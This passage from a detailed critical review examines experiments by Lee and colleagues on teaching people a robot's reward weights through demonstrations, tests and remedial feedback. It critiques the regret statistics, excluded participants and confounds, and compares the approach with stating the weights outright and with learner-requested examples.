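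Memory research doesn't clearly favor tests alone either. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had people learn word lists and tested them a week later. Repeated testing beat repeated study, but alternating between the two worked best. The loop alternates somewhat, because it shows the learner the right path after every wrong answer. This is effectively a demonstration, though on a cluttered map rather than a plain one.

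To support correcting mistakes immediately, Lee and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Albert Corbett and John Anderson, who compared four versions of a computer tutor for programming. Students who had to fix each error as soon as they made it finished the exercises fastest, but they did no better on later tests than students who could choose when to correct their errors or when to ask for feedback. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that immediate feedback saves time than that it improves how much people learn. The loop has to mark answers immediately anyway, because its next step depends on them.

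### From remembering to inferring

The testing effect mainly concerns remembering, as when a student tries to reproduce a passage they have read. A person predicting the robot's path on a new map has never seen the answer, so they have to infer the trade-off from examples, remember it, and plan with it.

In the mud lesson, working out the rule is probably harder than remembering it. Once someone has worked out that mud costs between two and four actions, they can easily remember it for a few minutes. If they never worked it out, they have nothing to retrieve, and asking them again won't help. This is a reason to expect less from the tests themselves than the prose experiments suggest, at least in a short session.

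The tests could still help in ways that the prose experiments didn't measure. To draw a path, the learner has to commit to an expectation before seeing what the robot does, and a counterfactual is that kind of expectation. A learner who has just drawn the long detour and then sees the robot drive through the mud knows which alternative to compare it with, while someone who only watches the demonstration may never form one. Nobody has tested this explanation separately, but it fits the group's account of how people learn from demonstrations better than an explanation based on memory does.

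### When the loop moves on too early, or not at all

The program treats a missed component as learned after one correct answer. A learner who picks at random between two plausible routes on a map has a 50 percent chance of passing the diagnostic test, a 75 percent chance of having passed by the first remedial test, and an 88 percent chance by the second. Requiring two correct answers in a row would catch more of these guesses but would make the session longer.

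A learner can also give the right answer because of a wrong belief. On a map like the one with the long detour, anyone who thinks mud carries only a small penalty will correctly predict that the robot drives through it. The learner in the mud session might have reacted to the correction by deciding that mud doesn't matter. They would then pass the remedial test, and the program would start the recharging lesson without checking again that they knew avoiding mud was worth a short detour.

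The program already has a way to choose better tests. In 2022, Lee and colleagues measured a test's difficulty by the share of a learner's possible beliefs that give the right answer. The smaller that share, the harder the test would be to pass with the wrong weights. The loop uses the filter to find a test of the missed component, but its published description doesn't include a limit on how many other beliefs would pass.

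Some evidence from ordinary teaching suggests that the standard for mastery matters. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* reports that students who had to meet a higher standard were less likely to forget what they had learned, although the difference shrank over time.

The opposite problem is that step 6 has no limit. A learner who keeps failing gets test after test, and the program never returns to a plain demonstration or tries another kind of explanation. In the 2024 experiment, Lee and colleagues excluded one person who went through far more demonstrations and tests than the others. They took the repeated failures on similar remedial tests as a sign of inattention. That may be right, but someone who was trying hard and had misunderstood the task could fail the same tests. Capping the number of tests and then offering a different kind of help would at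 least get such a person out of the cycle.

Lee acknowledges that the loop is still largely the same for everyone, since its settings don't change with the learner's performance.

The loop also needs a complete list of maps before it starts, because the program chooses every demonstration and test by searching that list. Each square that might contain mud doubles the number of maps, so the researchers kept the search manageable by deciding in advance where mud could appear. A robot that moves through continuous space has infinitely many possible situations, so Lee and colleagues say their method would first have to divide that space into a finite set.

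Lee proposes generating maps as needed during the lesson instead. The program would start from a missed component, such as the upper limit on the cost of mud, and search for a situation in which the robot's behavior reveals it. Researchers in the field of goal recognition design already work on the related problem of arranging an environment so that an agent has to reveal its goal as early as possible.

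## The 2024 experiment: does the loop improve prediction?

In 2024, Lee and colleagues found that people taught with the full loop predicted the robot's paths with 43 percent less regret than people who only watched a fixed set of demonstrations. The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from one of the two tasks, and the experiment can't show which part of the loop caused the improvement.

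### Three lessons of equal length

The researchers recruited 206 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. They were 18 to 67 years old, with an average age of 32, and about 70 percent were men. Everyone learned both the delivery task and the skateboard task, and the order varied from person to person. Each person had one of three kinds of lesson:

- **Open loop:** only demonstrations, which the program chose in advance by counterfactual reasoning, adding one knowledge component at a time.
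- **Partial loop:** demonstrations, a diagnostic test after each lesson, and a correction after each wrong answer.
- **Full loop:** all of this, plus remedial demonstrations and tests until the learner got the missed component right.

The delivery task had the familiar weights for mud, recharging and actions. The skateboard task's weights had all been negative in 2022, and people had trouble working out even which features were good. In 2024, two of them were positive. Each action reduced the reward by 1, but each move on the skateboard added 0.825 and each move along a marked path added 0.4875. A move on the skateboard therefore reduced the reward by only 0.175 overall.

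These weights make some decisions very close. Suppose fetching the skateboard adds two moves to the route. Picking it up takes another action, so the robot loses 3 units of reward and regains 0.825 with each move it rides. It should fetch the skateboard if it has four moves left to ride, for a net gain of 0.3, but it should walk if it has only three, because fetching the skateboard would then lose 0.525 overall.

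The length of a full-loop lesson depends on how many mistakes the learner makes, so the researchers ran the full-loop group first. The median number of demonstrations and tests in that group was 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard, and they gave the other two groups the same numbers.

This is a reasonable way to match the amount of material, because learners find out the robot's path on one more map each time they watch a demonstration or have a test marked. But drawing a path probably takes longer than watching one, so the groups may have spent different amounts of time learning.

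Running the full loop first also weakened the comparison. Anyone who signed up during that phase could only get the full loop, so people weren't assigned to lessons entirely at random. If the earlier volunteers happened to be more careful or better at puzzles, the loop would look more effective than it was.

After each lesson, participants drew the robot's path on six maps they hadn't seen. Two were easy, two medium and two hard, by the measure from the 2022 study. The researchers averaged each person's regret over these maps.

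### The main result

| Mean regret per map | Open | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.210 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Skateboard | 0.624 | 0.412 | 0.328 |
| Both tasks | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The type of lesson had a significant effect on regret overall ($p = 0.03$). When Lee and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, only the difference between the full and open loops was significant ($p = 0.027$). The 43 percent comes from the rounded averages in the bottom row, and the more precise figures for the two tasks give 41 percent.

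The size of the improvement is quite uncertain. The published statistics imply that regret had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across people, so the full loop's advantage was about 0.44 standard deviations. With a correction for comparing three groups, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, which corresponds to a reduction in regret of 4 to 79 percent.

The partial loop's average was about three quarters of the way from the open loop's to the full loop's. This suggests that tests and corrections produced most of the improvement and the remedial material added little. But the partial loop's average didn't differ significantly from either of the others, so the data are also compatible with the remedial material producing most of the improvement. If the gap between partial and full really is 0.04, a study would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have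 a good chance of detecting it.

The benefit also depended on the task ($p = 0.03$ for the interaction). On the skateboard task, the full loop did significantly better than the open loop ($p = 0.014$). On the delivery task, they differed by only 0.05, and the partial loop did as well as the full one. The skateboard task accounted for about 86 percent of the overall gap between the full and open loops.

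### Regret in wasted actions

Regret is easier to picture as wasted actions. In the delivery task, each action lowers the reward by 0.21 and each patch of mud lowers it by 0.64. People taught with the open loop therefore lost the equivalent of one action per map. Over six maps, that is about six misjudged detours of one action each, or two trips through mud that the robot could have avoided without losing any other reward. People taught with the full loop lost the equivalent of about four and a half actions over the six maps, or about one and a half fewer.

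The skateboard task has a different scale. Its raw weights are smaller, so dividing them by their length (about 1.39) leaves an ordinary action costing 0.72, more than three times as much as on the delivery task. The same errors look rather different in these units:

| Wasted actions per map | Open | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Skateboard | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

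Lee and colleagues report that regret was significantly higher on the skateboard task (0.45 on average, against 0.18 for delivery, $p < 0.001$) and take this as a sign that the task was harder. Measured in ordinary actions, though, people lost slightly less on the skateboard task. The full loop's advantage in regret was about six times as large on the skateboard task as on delivery, but its advantage in wasted actions was less than twice as large (0.41 against 0.24).

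Lee checked another way of making regret comparable across tasks, normalizing it by the reward of the robot's best path, because a ten-minute detour hardly matters on a five-hour journey but doubles a ten-minute walk. All the significant results for regret held under this measure, including the difference between the tasks and the larger benefit on the skateboard task.

Lee thinks the two measures agreed partly because the grids were of similar size and both sets of weights had a length of one. Lee recommends the normalized version for tasks on very different scales. But comparing raw regret is risky even between these two tasks, because an action carries a different penalty in each (0.21 and 0.72) although the weights have the same length.

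Percentages avoid the problem, since they don't depend on the units. The full loop reduced regret by 24 percent on the delivery task and by 47 percent on the skateboard task. So the benefit seems to have been larger on the skateboard task, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

### Smaller errors, but not clearly fewer

Lee and colleagues also marked each answer right or wrong. They write in the supplementary material that this analysis was "coarse and did not yield any significant results". They don't give the percentages, and they report only regret in the main paper.

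Regret separates near misses from blunders, but testing two measures makes a significant result more likely to arise by chance. A strict correction would double the main $p$-value to 0.054. That is probably too harsh because the two measures overlap a good deal, but the evidence was not strong even without the correction.

The two results can both be right. Someone who ignores a skateboard lying on the direct route, with six moves still to go, wastes about four actions. If 6 in 10 open-loop learners made one more mistake like this than they would have with the full loop, that would explain the whole gap on the skateboard task, but it would change the share of right answers by only about 10 percentage points on that task and 5 points over both. A difference that small would be easy to miss in a study of this size. Or people taught with the full loop may have made just as many mistakes, but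 smaller ones. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that they predict the robot's exact path more often.

The published results also don't show whether the loop fixed the problem from 2022, when counterfactual scaffolding helped on hard tests but hurt on easy ones. The 2024 tests again had three levels of difficulty, but the researchers report only the average across all three. If the gains came only on hard maps, the problem could remain. The data are public, so someone could check the results for each level.

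### What the learners thought of it

People taught with the full loop didn't feel that they had learned more. After every demonstration and test, participants rated whether it had improved their understanding, and at the end of each lesson they rated their attention and how well they understood the robot. The type of lesson had no significant effect on any of these ratings ($p = 0.22$ for improvement, 0.21 for attention and 0.41 for understanding).

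(The attention rating is the least reliable of these. It began as three questions, and the researchers dropped one about whether the time had passed quickly because the answers didn't fit well with the other two.)

The researchers also measured "perceived usability" by asking whether the lesson had been frustrating, confusing or taxing. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and higher scores meant less frustration. On the skateboard task, the partial loop averaged 2.64, significantly worse than the open loop's 3.21 ($p = 0.006$). The full loop averaged 2.82, which wasn't significantly different from either.

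Some people in the partial loop wrote that they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people find it frustrating to learn from a test that they have misunderstood something and then get no further teaching. This is a plausible reason to include remedial demonstrations even if they do little to reduce regret. But the lack of further teaching can't fully explain the frustration, because the full loop did offer more teaching and its average was still closer to the partial loop's than to the open loop's. One person in the full loop complained of being proved wrong each time they thought they had worked out the strategy.

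People in the open loop never had that experience. On the skateboard task they gave the highest average rating for understanding, 3.59 out of 5, against 3.29 for the full loop and 3.15 for the partial loop, and then made the worst predictions. The researchers found no significant difference in understanding, so this pattern may be noise, but it resembles Roediger and Karpicke's finding that students who only reread a passage were the most confident of remembering it. If the pattern is real, a robot shouldn't rely on people to tell it when they have learned enough.

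### Many people had the signs wrong

After the tests for each task, participants guessed the reward weights. Lee counted how many participants got the signs right, meaning they knew which features raise the reward and which lower it. The figures leave out a few people whose guesses the software failed to record.

| Had the signs right | Open | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) | 40 of 68 (59%) |
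| Skateboard | 36 of 66 (55%) | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) |

The results surprised Lee. Nearly half the participants had at least one sign wrong after 11 or 22 demonstrations and tests. On the delivery task, the share of right answers was 7 points higher with the full loop than with the open loop, but a gap that size between such small groups could easily be chance. On the skateboard task, where the loop had reduced regret the most, it made no difference to the share of right answers.

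This result is a problem for the theory behind the loop, which holds that a better lesson should lead to better weights. Lee takes it as further evidence that people don't perform IRL the way the algorithm does, and suspects that the harder task led some of them to copy what they had seen.

The question itself may have caused some of the errors. In the skateboard task, riding has a positive weight, but each move on the skateboard still lowers the total by 0.175 because the action itself subtracts 1. Someone who understood this might have written a small negative number for riding, and Lee would have marked it wrong. That doesn't explain the errors about mud, where the penalty and the action both lower the total. Some participants may also have been better at finding routes than at putting numbers on them.

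The filter starts from the belief that each action lowers the reward. The counts don't show which signs people got wrong, but if many of them were for actions, its estimate of those people's beliefs was wrong from the beginning.

### Why the tasks might differ

The loop helped more with one task than the other. Lee's main explanation, also given in the 2022 study, is that the skateboard task requires planning the whole route. Lee adds that a learner therefore can't judge the skateboard and action features separately. The number of reward features doesn't explain the difference, because both tasks have three.

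The skateboard task also has finer trade-offs. On the delivery map, the weights are multiples of a half, and the robot's choices differ by at least half an action. On the skateboard map, walking, taking the marked path and fetching the skateboard can differ by a small fraction of an action, so moving the robot's starting square by one can change which is best. Someone who knows the weights only roughly will predict the robot correctly on most delivery maps but make more mistakes in the skateboard task.

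Familiarity may matter too. Lee cites earlier work by Peizhu Qian and Vaibhav Unhelkar in which people had the most trouble with a navigation task with 400 states and did better on tasks with 3,200 and 80,000 states. The robot in the smallest task moved in ways that people found unintuitive.

Narayan later used the same two tasks with 39 people and found a difference that doesn't depend on the scale of regret. Right after the lesson, people gave significantly more exactly right answers on the delivery task ($p = 0.015$). This is better evidence that the skateboard task is harder than anything in the regret figures. (It is odd, then, that right-or-wrong marking found nothing significant in the 2024 study, which had five times as many people. Perhaps Lee and colleagues were referring only to the types of lesson.)

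Lee concludes from this that teaching by demonstration helps more in complex tasks. That may well be true, but two tasks are very little evidence. The skateboard lesson was also twice as long as the delivery lesson, so the full loop had about twice as many chances to find and correct a mistake. A larger benefit could come from the longer lesson as much as from the harder task. Testing Lee's conclusion would take several tasks of graded difficulty, with lessons of the same length.

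### Which part of the loop helped?

The full loop differs from the open loop in at least four ways: learners take tests, see corrections, get extra material on what they missed, and get that material in response to their own answers. The experiment compares learners who get all of these with learners who get none.

Practice alone might explain a good part of the result. People in the partial and full loops spent some of the lesson drawing paths on cluttered maps, as they later had to do in the final tests, while people in the open loop only watched. The open-loop group may have known the weights just as well but been worse at planning with them, or slower to notice a shortcut. In that case, drawing paths would help even if the program didn't model the learner's beliefs.

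To find out whether adapting to the learner matters, the researchers would need a group that gets the same remedial material regardless of its answers. The usual method is to pair people. One learner goes through the full loop, and a partner then gets the same sequence of demonstrations and tests, with corrections for their own mistakes. The only difference is that the sequence responds to the first learner's errors and not to the partner's. If the partners did just as well, the benefit would come from more practice and examples, which a fixed lesson could supply.

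Even this wouldn't show what the particle filter adds. The program needs the filter only to choose the map for the remedial demonstration or test, not to identify the missed component. Another group could get a remedial demonstration of the missed component on the simplest available map, chosen without estimating the learner's other beliefs. I suspect this would do nearly as well, because a single answer changes the filter's estimate so little, but nobody has tried it.

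Qian and colleagues ran the closest thing to the missing control, using a different teaching program. They taught 30 students in a laboratory at Rice University how a robot behaved in two tasks. Then they told the students that a software update might have changed the robot, and taught them the new behavior with three examples, two short quizzes and three more examples. The program used the quiz answers to choose the examples for half the students. It also asked the other half questions, but ignored their answers. Neither group learned whether its answers were right.

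The students whose answers were used to adapt the examples were better at ranking the robot's goals by priority. They scored 86 percent against 71 in the navigation task, and 88 against 77 in the rescue task. They also scored higher on questions about the robot's next action, but Qian and colleagues call only the improvement in goal rankings significant, and they don't report a $p$-value for either measure. With 15 people in each group, this is only weak evidence that adapting the examples helps. The experiment also tested a different skill from the one Lee and colleagues studied, since they asked people to predict whole paths.

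The open loop may also have been a weak baseline. Its demonstrations came from the counterfactual method, which in 2022 did no better overall than the older fixed sets. A fair test of whether a loop beats fixed teaching would compare it with the best fixed lesson anyone can design, perhaps one with practice questions. The partial loop comes close to such a lesson because its tests and corrections need no model of the individual learner. The full loop didn't significantly outperform it.

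### The people left out

The researchers removed two people, both from the full loop, which left 68 in each group.

One excluded participant had answered every diagnostic test correctly in both tasks and so never saw any remedial material. Removing this person probably made the full loop look slightly worse, since someone who makes no mistakes in the lesson is likely to do well afterward. But the exclusion is hard to justify, because it is normal for some learners in the full loop to need no help, and excluding more of them would bias the comparison.

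Of the 70 people in the full loop, 69 got at least one test wrong, although the tests came straight after the demonstrations. A fixed lesson continues as if the viewer has understood everything so far, and for nearly everyone this was false at some point.

The other was the person whose repeated failures Lee and colleagues attributed to inattention. This person's total number of demonstrations and tests was more than three standard deviations above the group's average. If the loop failed to teach this person, removing them makes the loop look better. The open loop had no comparable rule because everyone in it saw the same number of demonstrations, so an inattentive viewer would have gone undetected.

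But one person can't change the result much. If both people were included and the first had a regret of zero, the second would need an average regret of about 1.6 per map, roughly four times the open loop's average, to push the main comparison past the usual threshold. Someone clicking at random could have a regret that high, but a moderately confused learner wouldn't.

People who dropped out could affect the comparison more. Learners who struggled in the full loop had the longest sessions and the most reason to quit, while those in the open loop could watch to the end like anyone else. If several people quit the full loop, the 70 who finished it would have been better learners than average from the start. The researchers don't report how many people dropped out.

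(One of the remaining participants had a test answer missing, which left 2,447 answers instead of 2,448. This makes no difference.)

### Has anyone repeated it?

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. Narayan used the same tasks and curriculum but gave everyone a version of the partial loop, so that study has no open or full loop for comparison. A follow-up journal article by the same three researchers, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), compares the loop with simply stating the weights. It doesn't provide a second test, because its full-loop figures for regret are identical to those from the 2024 experiment and apparently come from the same 68 people.

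A replication would probably need more people than Narayan's minimum of 20 per group, which is estimated from the effects in earlier work. A simple comparison of the full and open loops would need about 80 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. If the true advantage is half as large, which is consistent with the 2024 data, it would need more than 300 per group. Adding a group of paired learners would raise the number again, because the difference between them and the full loop is likely to be even smaller.

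## Two alternatives: stating the weights, and letting the learner ask

The full loop typically took 11 demonstrations and tests to teach the delivery robot's three reward weights, and 22 to teach the skateboard robot's. A single page could list the three weights instead. The learner could also ask questions, for example by setting up a map with mud and seeing what the robot does there.

Researchers have tested both alternatives with people. Those who only read the weights predicted the robot's paths much worse than those who went through the loop of demonstrations and tests. Those who could ask questions seemed to do somewhat better than those who couldn't, but the study had only 24 participants and the difference may be due to chance.

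### The weights on a page

Lee ran the first comparison as a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, and Lee and colleagues published it in a journal in December 2025. It used the same two tasks, and people again drew the robot's path on six new maps per task.

One group saw the weights as a bar graph with the values written out. They got no demonstrations or practice, and went straight to a few rating questions and then the tests. The numbers stayed on every later page, including the tests, so nobody had to remember them. A second group had the full loop without the numbers, and a third had both. Each group had 68 people.

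| | Stated weights | Full loop | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, delivery | 0.254 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| Regret, skateboard | 1.070 | 0.328 | 0.320 |
| Regret, both tasks | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Wasted actions per map, delivery | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Wasted actions per map, skateboard | 1.48 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

(The last two rows convert regret into ordinary actions, because an action carries a different penalty in each task.)

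Across both tasks, stated weights led to significantly higher regret than either of the other lessons ($p < 0.001$ for each). The published statistics imply that the gap between stated weights and the full loop was about one standard deviation, more than twice the full loop's advantage over fixed demonstrations.

Most of the gap came from the skateboard task. On the delivery task, people who had both did significantly better than people who had only the numbers ($p = 0.005$), but the full loop's advantage was not significant ($p = 0.08$). Lee concludes that numbers alone become less adequate as tasks get more complex. Converting regret into actions also supports this, but less strongly. The full loop saved 0.45 actions per map on the delivery task and 1.03 on the skateboard task, while the gap in raw regret was about eight times as large on the skateboard task as on the delivery task.

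### The same 68 people twice

Lee writes that the study had 204 participants, with 68 randomly assigned to each lesson, but the full-loop group appears to be the one from the 2024 experiment.

Lee's tables cover both studies and list five kinds of lesson, with a single column for the full loop. Averaging that column with the open and partial loops gives the overall averages Lee reports for the first study, and averaging it with stated weights and the combined lesson gives the overall averages for the second. Apart from rounding, this holds for regret, usability and understanding on both tasks. Two separate groups of 68 people would almost never match that closely, so both studies probably used the same full-loop group.

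So the comparison between stated weights and the full loop is probably between people who signed up at different times. The group given only the weights and the group given both the weights and the loop may well have been randomized together, so comparing them is safer. Those who also went through the loop had about two thirds less regret, and a gap that large is unlikely to come from differences in recruitment.

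The experiment can't separate the effect of teaching from that of practice, because the stated-weights group drew its first path on a test, whereas the combined group had already drawn several and seen corrections.

The open-loop group from 2024 is a partial check, because those people didn't draw any paths during their lesson either. Their average regret was 0.42, against 0.66 for the people who had only the numbers. The averages are about three and a half standard errors apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, although the groups again come from different studies. People seem to have learned something from watching the robot that they didn't learn from reading its weights.

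### Why the weights aren't enough

Someone who knows the weights still has to find the best route. Suppose the skateboard robot's goal is six moves away, and the robot has three sensible options:

- It can walk straight there, for a score of −6.
- It can take eight moves, five of them along a marked path. This scores $-8 + 5 \times 0.4875 \approx -5.56$.
- It can fetch the skateboard. This also takes eight moves, plus one action to pick the skateboard up, and the robot rides for the last four moves. The score is $-9 + 4 \times 0.825 = -5.70$.

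The robot takes the marked path. If the skateboard were one square earlier on the third route, the robot could ride for five moves, the score would rise to −4.88, and fetching the skateboard would be best. The page of weights doesn't show any of the three routes, so a person has to notice them all before adding up their scores.

Close sums like these can explain only part of the result. Picking the worst of the three routes wastes less than half an action, but people who had only the numbers wasted about one and a half actions per map on this task. They must often have missed a much better route or misunderstood the numbers. For example, someone might see that riding has a positive weight and send the robot on a longer ride to collect more of it, although each ridden move still lowers the total. Lee doesn't report which kinds of wrong path people drew.

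The combined group had the exact weights in front of them on every test, so they didn't need to infer them, and a perfect planner would have had zero regret. Their regret of 0.32 on the skateboard task must have come from poor planning, misreading or inattention. The full-loop group had almost the same regret without seeing the weights, even though only 54 percent of them could say afterward which weights were positive and which were negative.

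If telling people the right weights makes so little difference after they have been through the loop, wrong beliefs about the weights probably weren't what limited their performance. Seeing the weights may have helped a little on the delivery task, where the combined group wasted about 0.2 fewer actions per map, but Lee found no significant difference between the two groups.

The loop may instead work largely because it shows people which routes are worth considering. Someone who has watched the robot fetch the skateboard several times will at least think of fetching it. Testing a group that had the numbers and practiced drawing paths, but saw no chosen demonstrations, would help settle this. The program could also do the arithmetic by showing a running total as people drew, so they would only have to search for a good route.

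Lee mentions a similar result from research on apartment prices. People who saw the full details of a model with eight features were worse at predicting its output than the study's other main groups, including one that saw a model with two features. The researchers suspected information overload. Overload seems less likely with three weights, but in both cases people had all the information they needed and couldn't use it.

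### Confident and wrong

People who had only the numbers rated their understanding of the robot at 4.21 out of 5 on average, against 3.65 for the full loop ($p < 0.001$). Their rating was slightly higher for the skateboard task (4.28) than for the delivery task (4.15), but they then made the worst predictions of any group on the skateboard task.

They gave these ratings before the tests, and Lee suspects they would have been less confident afterward. But a person deciding whether to keep studying hasn't been tested yet either. Lee warns that people may stop too early if they have to judge when they have learned enough.

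Stated weights also scored higher for usability, again because of the skateboard task, where they averaged 3.69 out of 5 and the full loop averaged 2.82. This is unsurprising, since low scores mean frustration, and the people given the weights had only read a page, while those in the full loop had worked through a whole lesson and often got the answers wrong.

Several people wanted something their lesson lacked. Two who were given only the numbers asked for an example of the robot's behavior, and one in the full loop wished the robot had explained what moving into the colored squares did.

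People were happier with the loop when it also stated the weights, though their predictions barely changed. The combined group rated each demonstration or test as more helpful than the full-loop group did (3.77 against 3.23) and reported paying more attention (4.46 against 4.22). One person wrote that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of the skateboard. Another already knew from the weights what a demonstration was meant to teach. A teacher who has the weights might as well include them, since stating them takes one page and didn't seem to hurt.

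### Features and behavior

Lee tested stated weights because Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that they worked well. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah considered a different use, in which a robot is learning what a person wants and the person needs to see what it has got wrong so far in order to correct it. They distinguished explanations of a reward's features and weights from explanations of the behavior the reward leads to. They also warned that people might not be able to turn weights into a plan.

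That paper proposed an experiment, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) reported the results. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and took more mental effort. Stating the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features. According to Lee, it did best on both the tests and people's ratings.

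This looks like the opposite of Lee's result, but the two studies differ in at least three ways. Sanneman and Shah compared stated weights with Highlights, one of the methods that show the moments when the robot's choice matters most. Highlights doesn't test the learner or correct mistakes, so their comparison included nothing like the loop.

They also measured understanding in several ways. Some of their questions were about the reward itself, such as which features belong to it, and someone looking at a list of weights can practically read off the answers. Lee had people draw whole paths, which requires much more planning.

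The third difference is the measure of complexity. Sanneman and Shah used the number of features, while Lee's two tasks have the same number of features but differ in how much planning they need. Stating the weights could work well as features are added and still fail when a person has to plan a whole route.

*Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman's doctoral thesis (2023), gives further evidence that a person can have one kind of understanding without the other. Sanneman devised four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's, tested them on people, and used factor analysis to see which measures varied together. The analysis found two components. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the robot's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behavior is.

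Lee's groups fit this distinction. People given only the weights predicted the robot's behavior badly, while the full-loop group had a weak grasp of the weights but predicted the behavior fairly well. A study that measured only knowledge of the weights, or only prediction, could reach the wrong conclusion about which lesson was better.

### Fewer numbers, or none

Even when people can use a long list of weights, it can add to their workload. Sanneman and Shah found this when they gave people all or nearly all of the reward. When rewards had many features, people found it easier to work with an abstraction, a simplified version of the reward. For instance, a robot with separate penalties for mud, gravel and sand might present them as one penalty for rough ground. People understood the reward better from abstractions than from any other method except stating the reward directly.

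Simplifying a reward also makes it less accurate. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (Sanneman and Tucker, 2023) studied this in a grid navigation task and a task about colors. The abstractions varied in complexity and in distortion, meaning how far they departed from the true reward. More complex abstractions increased people's workload, and more distorted ones reduced their understanding.

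An abstraction would add little for the delivery robot, which has only three weights. With ten or more features it could matter a good deal, and the loop would need something similar, because the number of lessons grows quickly as features are added. According to Sanneman's thesis, the right abstraction depends on the task and the person, so somebody still has to choose it.

A robot's designers can also describe its behavior in words instead of numbers. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to write such summaries. (This is Sahar Admoni, not Henny Admoni of the Carnegie Mellon group.) In a large user study, 75.5 percent of participants preferred the written summaries to explanations based on demonstrations. But preference is a poor guide to how well people will predict the robot, since Lee's participants found the page of numbers easier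 than the loop and learned less from it.

### Asking the robot

Stating the weights requires no information from the learner. The opposite approach lets the learner decide what to look at. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) describes AI Teacher, a program that chooses some examples itself and also lets the learner change the map and ask which action the robot would take there.

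A request like this can be very efficient. Someone who wanted to know how the delivery robot treats mud could put one patch in its way, first with a two-action detour available and then with a four-action one. At the fork, the robot's next move would be around the mud in the first case and through it in the second, and seeing those two moves would give the learner everything in the mud lesson.

AI Teacher keeps a list of policies the learner might expect the robot to follow, and uses it to choose its own examples. After each example, it updates the probability of each policy with Bayes' rule, much as Huang and colleagues did with candidate weights. It permanently rules out any policy that would never take the action the robot took.

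The program then scores the learner's likely knowledge as

$$\sum_{e} b'(e)\, K_e,$$

where $b'(e)$ is the updated probability of candidate $e$, and $K_e$ is the share of states in which that candidate predicts the robot's action correctly. It looks for a series of examples that raises this score, using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. It can therefore pick an example that teaches little by itself but makes a later one more useful. The program by Lee and colleagues picks the best next demonstration without looking further ahead.

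The list of candidates is cruder than a particle filter. Qian and Unhelkar generated it by shuffling the robot's true weights among its features. The delivery robot's three weights would give six candidates, some of which would reward mud or penalize recharging. None of the six would penalize actions and also penalize mud more than four actions, so the program could not represent the learner in the mud lesson who expects the long detour. Shuffling makes more sense for the tasks Qian and Unhelkar used, in which people mostly had to learn the robot's priorities.

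### Twenty-four students and three robots

In the study, 24 participants from Rice University, aged 18 to 31, each learned about three simulated robots. The rescue robot put out a fire, cleared debris, picked up a patient and went to a hospital, in that order, while avoiding a pond. The navigation robot headed for the nearest odd-numbered door. The recycling robot sorted items from a conveyor belt.

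Each person learned about one robot by watching chosen examples, another by requesting examples, and the third by a mixture of the two. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Everyone had 25 examples per robot, each showing one action in one state. Chosen examples came in runs of five, and in the mixed condition people decided how many of the 25 to request.

The final exam had 20 multiple-choice questions about what the robot would do next and one that asked people to rank the robot's objectives. Across all conditions, people got 75 percent of the multiple-choice questions right.

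The mixed method beat chosen examples alone for all three robots. The largest gap Qian and Unhelkar highlight was for the recycling robot, where people averaged 90 percent with the mixed method and 68 percent with chosen examples alone. Requests alone did about as well as the mixed method.

But the overall differences weren't significant, either for predicting actions ($p = 0.17$) or for ranking objectives ($p = 0.22$). Only people's ratings of the experience differed significantly between the methods, and just barely ($p = 0.049$). The recycling result also comes from comparing about eight people with eight others, because each person used only one method per robot. Lee and colleagues say the mixture gave the best objective results as well as the best subjective ones, which overstates the findings.

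Another problem is that the group without requests didn't get AI Teacher's own examples. Theirs came from the older algorithm by Huang and colleagues, which had been the strongest competitor in simulations. The mixture's better scores could therefore have come from better examples rather than from the chance to ask.

People liked making requests. In the survey afterward, 92 percent rated their own requests as important to their learning, and 63 percent said the same of the quizzes. Three quarters wanted both kinds of example, in proportions they chose themselves. One participant said requests let them check unusual cases that were otherwise hard to work out.

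### Knowing what to ask

The results for requests alone are encouraging because, if they hold up, learners can often find the gaps in their own knowledge. A program that only answers requests doesn't have to model the learner. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people may identify these gaps better than their program can predict them.

Requests help less when a learner is sure of a mistaken belief. Someone who sees the two-action detour and concludes that the robot always avoids mud has little reason to ask about a four-action detour. The loop's program would look for a map with that longer detour because the learner probably expects the wrong path there.

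Confidence is a related problem. The people who read the skateboard robot's weights felt they understood it, and would probably have asked few questions if they had been free to stop. The Rice study required everyone to use all 25 examples. Lee proposes studying learners who can choose when to stop.

AI Teacher's quizzes might have revealed such mistakes, but the program didn't use the answers to update its estimate of the learner. It also didn't tell people whether their answers were right, though they could check by making a request. Qian and Unhelkar named personalizing the chosen examples as future work, and Qian and colleagues pursued this in 2024 with PPS. Like the loop, PPS bases its model of each person on quiz answers rather than on what the learner chooses to ask.

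In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies*, Qian and Unhelkar (2024) let people interact with a physical robot as well as a virtual one, and found advantages in combining the two.

### What each method needs

The methods demand different things of the learner and of the people who build the robot.

| Method | What the learner provides | What the program needs |
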